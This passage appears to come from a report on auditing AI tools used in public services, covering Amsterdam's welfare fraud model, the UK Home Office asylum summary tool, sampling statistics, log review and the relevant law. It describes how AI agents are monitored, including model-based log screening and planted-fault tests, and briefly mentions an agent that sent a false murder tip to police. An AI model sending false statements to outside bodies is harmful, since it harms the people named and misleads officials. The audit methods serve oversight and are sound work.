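The cause is only partly clear. Investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary use. A model trained on so many problem cases will tend to flag too many people. Lighthouse points out that a higher threshold could have fixed this, but the makeup of the training data would not explain why the bias changed direction.

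In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, on a system it had hoped would save €2.4 million a year. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing.

Stopping the pilot was reasonable because the model had failed on both fairness and usefulness, which the pilot was meant to test. But stopping also returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the decision "a bit like no decision". The city has postponed its promised report on caseworkers' biases several times. Instead of stopping, the city could have kept the model running in the background, without affecting applicants, while it measured the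 caseworkers and the model on the same files.

It is unclear whether the pilot allowed that comparison. The joint investigation describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse's technical account describes the model replacing the caseworkers entirely.

Lighthouse also goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another when groups have different error rates. A perfect model would have flagged nobody wrongly, which would have removed the gaps in the last three rows of the table and narrowed the gap in the first row from 18 points to 13. The identity only means that an imperfect model can't produce equal results for the groups on every measure at once.

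The investigation is a useful model for outside audits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse designed the tests, the city ran them, and Lighthouse received only the totals. This arrangement requires some trust in the city. The city also couldn't recreate how it had split the data into training and test cases, a problem any office can avoid by saving the split.

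### How many cases a test needs

Some of the reversal in Amsterdam could have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a ratio of 1.22. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

An auditor can work out the necessary number of cases in advance. To detect a difference between two rates, a and b, the number needed in each group is roughly

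n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table applies these values to an agent that recommends refusing 20% of one group.

| Refusal rate in the other group | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 290 |
| 25% | 1,090 |
| 22% | 6,500 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many files. If a group makes up 5% of claimants, the office would have to draw almost 22,000 files at random to get 1,090 from that group, so it should oversample the group instead.

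Paired tests need far fewer files because the two versions of each file differ only in the trait being tested. If the agent refuses only the woman's version in 6% of pairs and only the man's in 1%, about 220 pairs would be enough to detect the five-point gap. But paired tests can't show whether either version got the right answer.

Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Lighthouse obtained results for eight ways of dividing the applicants. If an auditor made eight independent comparisons on a perfectly fair system, there would be a 34% chance that at least one looked biased at the 5% significance level. The office should name its most important comparisons beforehand, then test any unexpected result on new cases before acting on it.

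The office also needs to check some people the agent did not flag, or it can't calculate the false negative rate. It can review a random sample of their files on paper, with no consequences for the claimants, so that nobody is investigated only for the sake of the audit.

### Tracing each statement to its source

To check whether a summary is true, which group error rates don't measure, the auditor splits it into separate factual statements and looks for the passage that supports each one. The auditor also has to search the rest of the file for anything that contradicts them. An auditor who looked only for support would find page 31 and mark "The claimant has a history of undeclared work" as supported, missing the contradicting passage on page 96.

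To find omissions, the auditor works from the file to the summary. Someone who hasn't seen the summary lists the facts in the file that matter most to the decision, and the auditor counts how many of them appear in the summary. Neither check can detect an error in the file itself, such as a wage record that belongs to someone else.

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers decide the claims. In a 2024 pilot, specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average.

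The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said the lack of references reduced the time saved, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the information. References would have made it much easier for caseworkers and auditors to trace each point.

The Home Office reported that the tool did not appear to affect the quality of decisions, but the pilot could have missed a considerable effect. It logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, and reviewers checked only a sample. Even if they had checked every decision, and 20% of those made without the tool were poor, about 34% of those made with it would have had to be poor for the comparison to detect the difference reliably.

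The tool went into operational use on 27 April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Specialists now check only a sample of its summaries. Between April and July they checked 203, and 22% failed the first review. They reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

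Thirty failures out of 203 is a rate of 15%, which is the better estimate if the second review was more careful. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between 11% and 20%. At 15%, the Home Office's specialists would reject about 1,500 of every 10,000 summaries.

The pilot's 9% and the later 15% don't measure quite the same thing. A summary now fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency, according to a freedom-of-information reply quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). Specialists also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score on that can't make it fail. A summary that omits a crucial fact could therefore pass, so the true share of seriously flawed summaries may be higher than 15%.

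Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's report from October 2026, criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That figure assumes about 70,000 cases, an estimate used because the number of summaries is not public. The low percentage is the weaker part of the group's complaint, because a random sample of 203 gives almost the same precision whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. The more serious problems are the treatment of omissions and the size of the sample, which is far too small to compare nationalities.

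The Home Office defended the tools in a statement to the magazine WIRED, saying that caseworkers must read all the evidence and that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved are time caseworkers would have spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. A good summary might help someone read a whole transcript faster, but it could also encourage skimming, and the pilot measured only the time. Applicants would be the most likely to spot an omission, but the Home Office does not tell them about the summary or let them see it.

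A clean result also has limits. Suppose an auditor draws 300 statements at random from the benefit agent's summaries and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an auditor checks 300 statements from an agent's summaries and finds no false ones, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of false statements is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, about 18% of 20-statement summaries would contain at least one false statement, if errors were independent. The 300 statements should come from many different summaries, because one misread page can produce several false statements.

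### Reading the logs

The office needs an action log of each run, because a summary doesn't show what the agent read and ignored. The log should record the model's version and instructions, every search with all its results, every page the agent opened, each draft, each action outside the system, and what the caseworker changed before signing. If the log keeps only the six passages that the agent used, an auditor can't tell whether the search missed page 96 or the agent dropped it after the search found it. The office would need a better search tool to fix the first fault, and a better model or clearer instructions to fix the second.

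Some agents also write out their reasoning as they work. That text is worth keeping, but it may not describe what produced the answer, so an auditor should trust the record of searches and page views more. The log will contain medical and financial details, so the office has to limit who can read it. The office must also keep the log at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

Nobody can read a million logs, so auditors commonly use simple software to pick out logs with some warning sign, have a language model read those, and have people read the ones the model flags. Anthropic did something similar when it searched 481 million records for break-ins.

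The screening model also makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of a million logs contain a false statement sent to another office, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. People will have to read about 5,900 flagged logs, of which only 900, or 15%, contain such a false statement. The model misses the other 100.

Those 100 are very hard to find by sampling. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen cleared logs, there is a 74% chance they will find none of them. Such a sample can rule out the possibility that the model misses most of the faults in a large number of logs, but it can't show that the model catches 90% of faults.

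A better method is to plant known faults. The auditor copies 200 ordinary logs, inserts one false statement into each, and mixes them in with the rest. If the model checking the logs finds 180 of them, its true catch rate for faults like these is probably between 85% and 93%. The result applies only to the kinds of fault that the auditor thought to plant. For example, an auditor testing for break-ins would not have planted a polite message to a murder inquiry, so the test would not show whether the model can catch one.

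Using two separate reviewers allows a rough estimate of how many faulty logs both missed. Suppose a model finds 80 faulty logs in a batch and a person finds 60 in the same batch, with 48 on both lists. The model has found 48 of the person's 60, or 80%. If it found the same share of all faulty logs, the batch contains about 100. The two reviewers have found 92 between them, so about eight remain. This estimate assumes that their misses are unrelated, so it would be too low if the second reviewer were a copy of the same model.

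### Testing the people who check

Nearly every official defence of these systems relies on a human reviewer, so the reviewer needs testing as much as the software does. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject, but it means little by itself. A 5% override rate could mean that the agent is wrong 5% of the time and caseworkers catch every error. It could also mean that the agent is wrong 20% of the time and they catch only a quarter of its errors, which leaves 15% of claimants with a wrong decision.

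Asking staff isn't enough either. The Home Office interviewed users, including 11 who had used the summary tool, to explore the risk of over-reliance. None felt the tool had influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but people are poor judges of what influences them. Glickman and Sharot's volunteers underestimated how much a biased algorithm had swayed them.

An auditor can measure the influence directly by planting errors in the summaries. The office could take 400 closed files and add one false statement to each of 100 summaries, such as a withdrawn allegation presented as fact. Caseworkers decide all 400 as if they were live, and the auditor counts how many planted errors they catch and how many true statements they wrongly reject. A second group decides the same files without summaries. If the first group makes more wrong decisions than the second on the altered files, the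 summaries are misleading people even though a human reviews every case. Planted errors should never go into a live file, because someone could lose their income if a caseworker misses one.

The log can also show when a caseworker can't have checked the allegation against its source, for example because she approved a 140-page file after four minutes without opening page 31. Opening the page doesn't prove that she read it, though, and staff who know that someone counts page views may just click through them. Caseworkers may also be more careful than usual if they know about a planted-error test, so the catch rate is probably an upper limit on how often they catch errors in their normal work.

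Experiments on officials have not always found automation bias. In the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The result held in a third experiment with 1,345 civil servants.

This is good evidence that officials don't defer to an algorithm merely because it is one. It doesn't show that they check advice well, since they may defer too much to both algorithms and experts. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when officials were unusually alert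 to discrimination. An office should therefore compare catch rates between groups of claimants, in case its caseworkers question false allegations less often when the claimant has a foreign name.

### Watching the system in use

Amsterdam's pilot shows why the audit has to continue after launch. Applicants may change, staff may come to trust the agent more, and the vendor may replace the model. Auditors have to repeat the earlier tests on each new model version, since GPT-5 accepted planted medical details more often than GPT-4o did.

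For continuous monitoring, the office could choose 50 finished files at random each month and have someone redo them from scratch. Suppose 5% of files normally contain a serious error. If the office investigates whenever it finds six or more in a month, it would have a false alarm about once every two years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the office would notice after two or three months on average. An agent can process many files in that time, so actions that are hard to reverse, such as stopping a payment, also need a check before they take effect.

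An office that keeps a small random share of cases away from the agent can compare results with and without it. The Home Office can't make this comparison for its asylum tool because it gave the tool to every caseworker. The tool was meant to save time, but Open Rights Group found that the average monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Staffing, policy or the mix of cases might explain the drop, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the tool contributed.

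Waiting for complaints is a weak way to monitor an agent. Caseworkers can report bad asylum summaries to an inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean about 1,500 bad ones. A minister confirmed in August that testing has stopped for a companion tool, which answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in other countries.

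The office should also decide in advance who can switch the agent off and what result would require them to do it. Groot Wassink had that authority and used it. Without a written threshold, staff who have spent years on a project may keep wanting to extend it by another year.

### What the law required in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, but the most relevant ones do not apply yet. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used for certain purposes in areas including law enforcement, migration, justice and essential public services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Developers of these systems will have to build in automatic logging and human oversight and examine their data for bias. Public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before using the systems and keep the logs for at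 least six months.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

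Systems on the market before the new date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them later. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A European benefit office that bought an agent in 2026 could therefore run it unchanged for almost four years before the rules applied.

Some European duties already apply. The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot, took effect in August 2026. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions. The 2026 amendment also helps auditors by giving organisations that use AI, not only those that develop high-risk systems, a legal basis for processing sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect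 and correct bias. An office needs such data to calculate error rates by ethnic group.

An agent that only searches or summarises may fall outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. The Act exempts systems that do a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a person's assessment, unless they profile people. A developer could argue that the search of Mrs Hollis's file was preparatory, but a critic could answer that a summary describing her "history of undeclared work" evaluates her conduct and so amounts to profiling.

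In the United States, the White House budget office's rules of April 2025 require federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. These requirements apply when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, so they probably don't cover most retrieval and drafting. The rules also don't bind state governments, local police or the courts, so they don't cover Utah's prescription trial, police reports drafted by Draft One or any of the three sets of faulty court orders.

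British central government bodies must publish records describing their algorithmic tools, but these records are not audits. Relying on such descriptions is risky. In Amsterdam, the live pilot contradicted the register entry's claims about both fairness and accuracy. As of late October 2026, neither asylum tool was on the British register, although the courts and prosecution services had listed their own summarising tools. The Home Office told Illingworth's sources that development began before records became compulsory and that it was completing the records retrospectively. It plans no independent audit, though the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while deciding what to inspect next year.

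British public bodies must also consider how their work affects equality, and the Home Office says its assessments show that the asylum tools comply. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 concluded that the department's use of them was probably unlawful, but no court has ruled on this. Police forces and local councils don't have to publish records, so the publication duty would not have covered West Midlands Police or a council that used Gemma to summarise care needs. A register also would not list a tool that staff use without permission, as they did with Copilot in Birmingham.

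The American and British rules apply to public bodies that use AI, so neither would have required anyone to audit the agent that sent the false murder tip. The Philadelphia police had not deployed it and did not know it existed.
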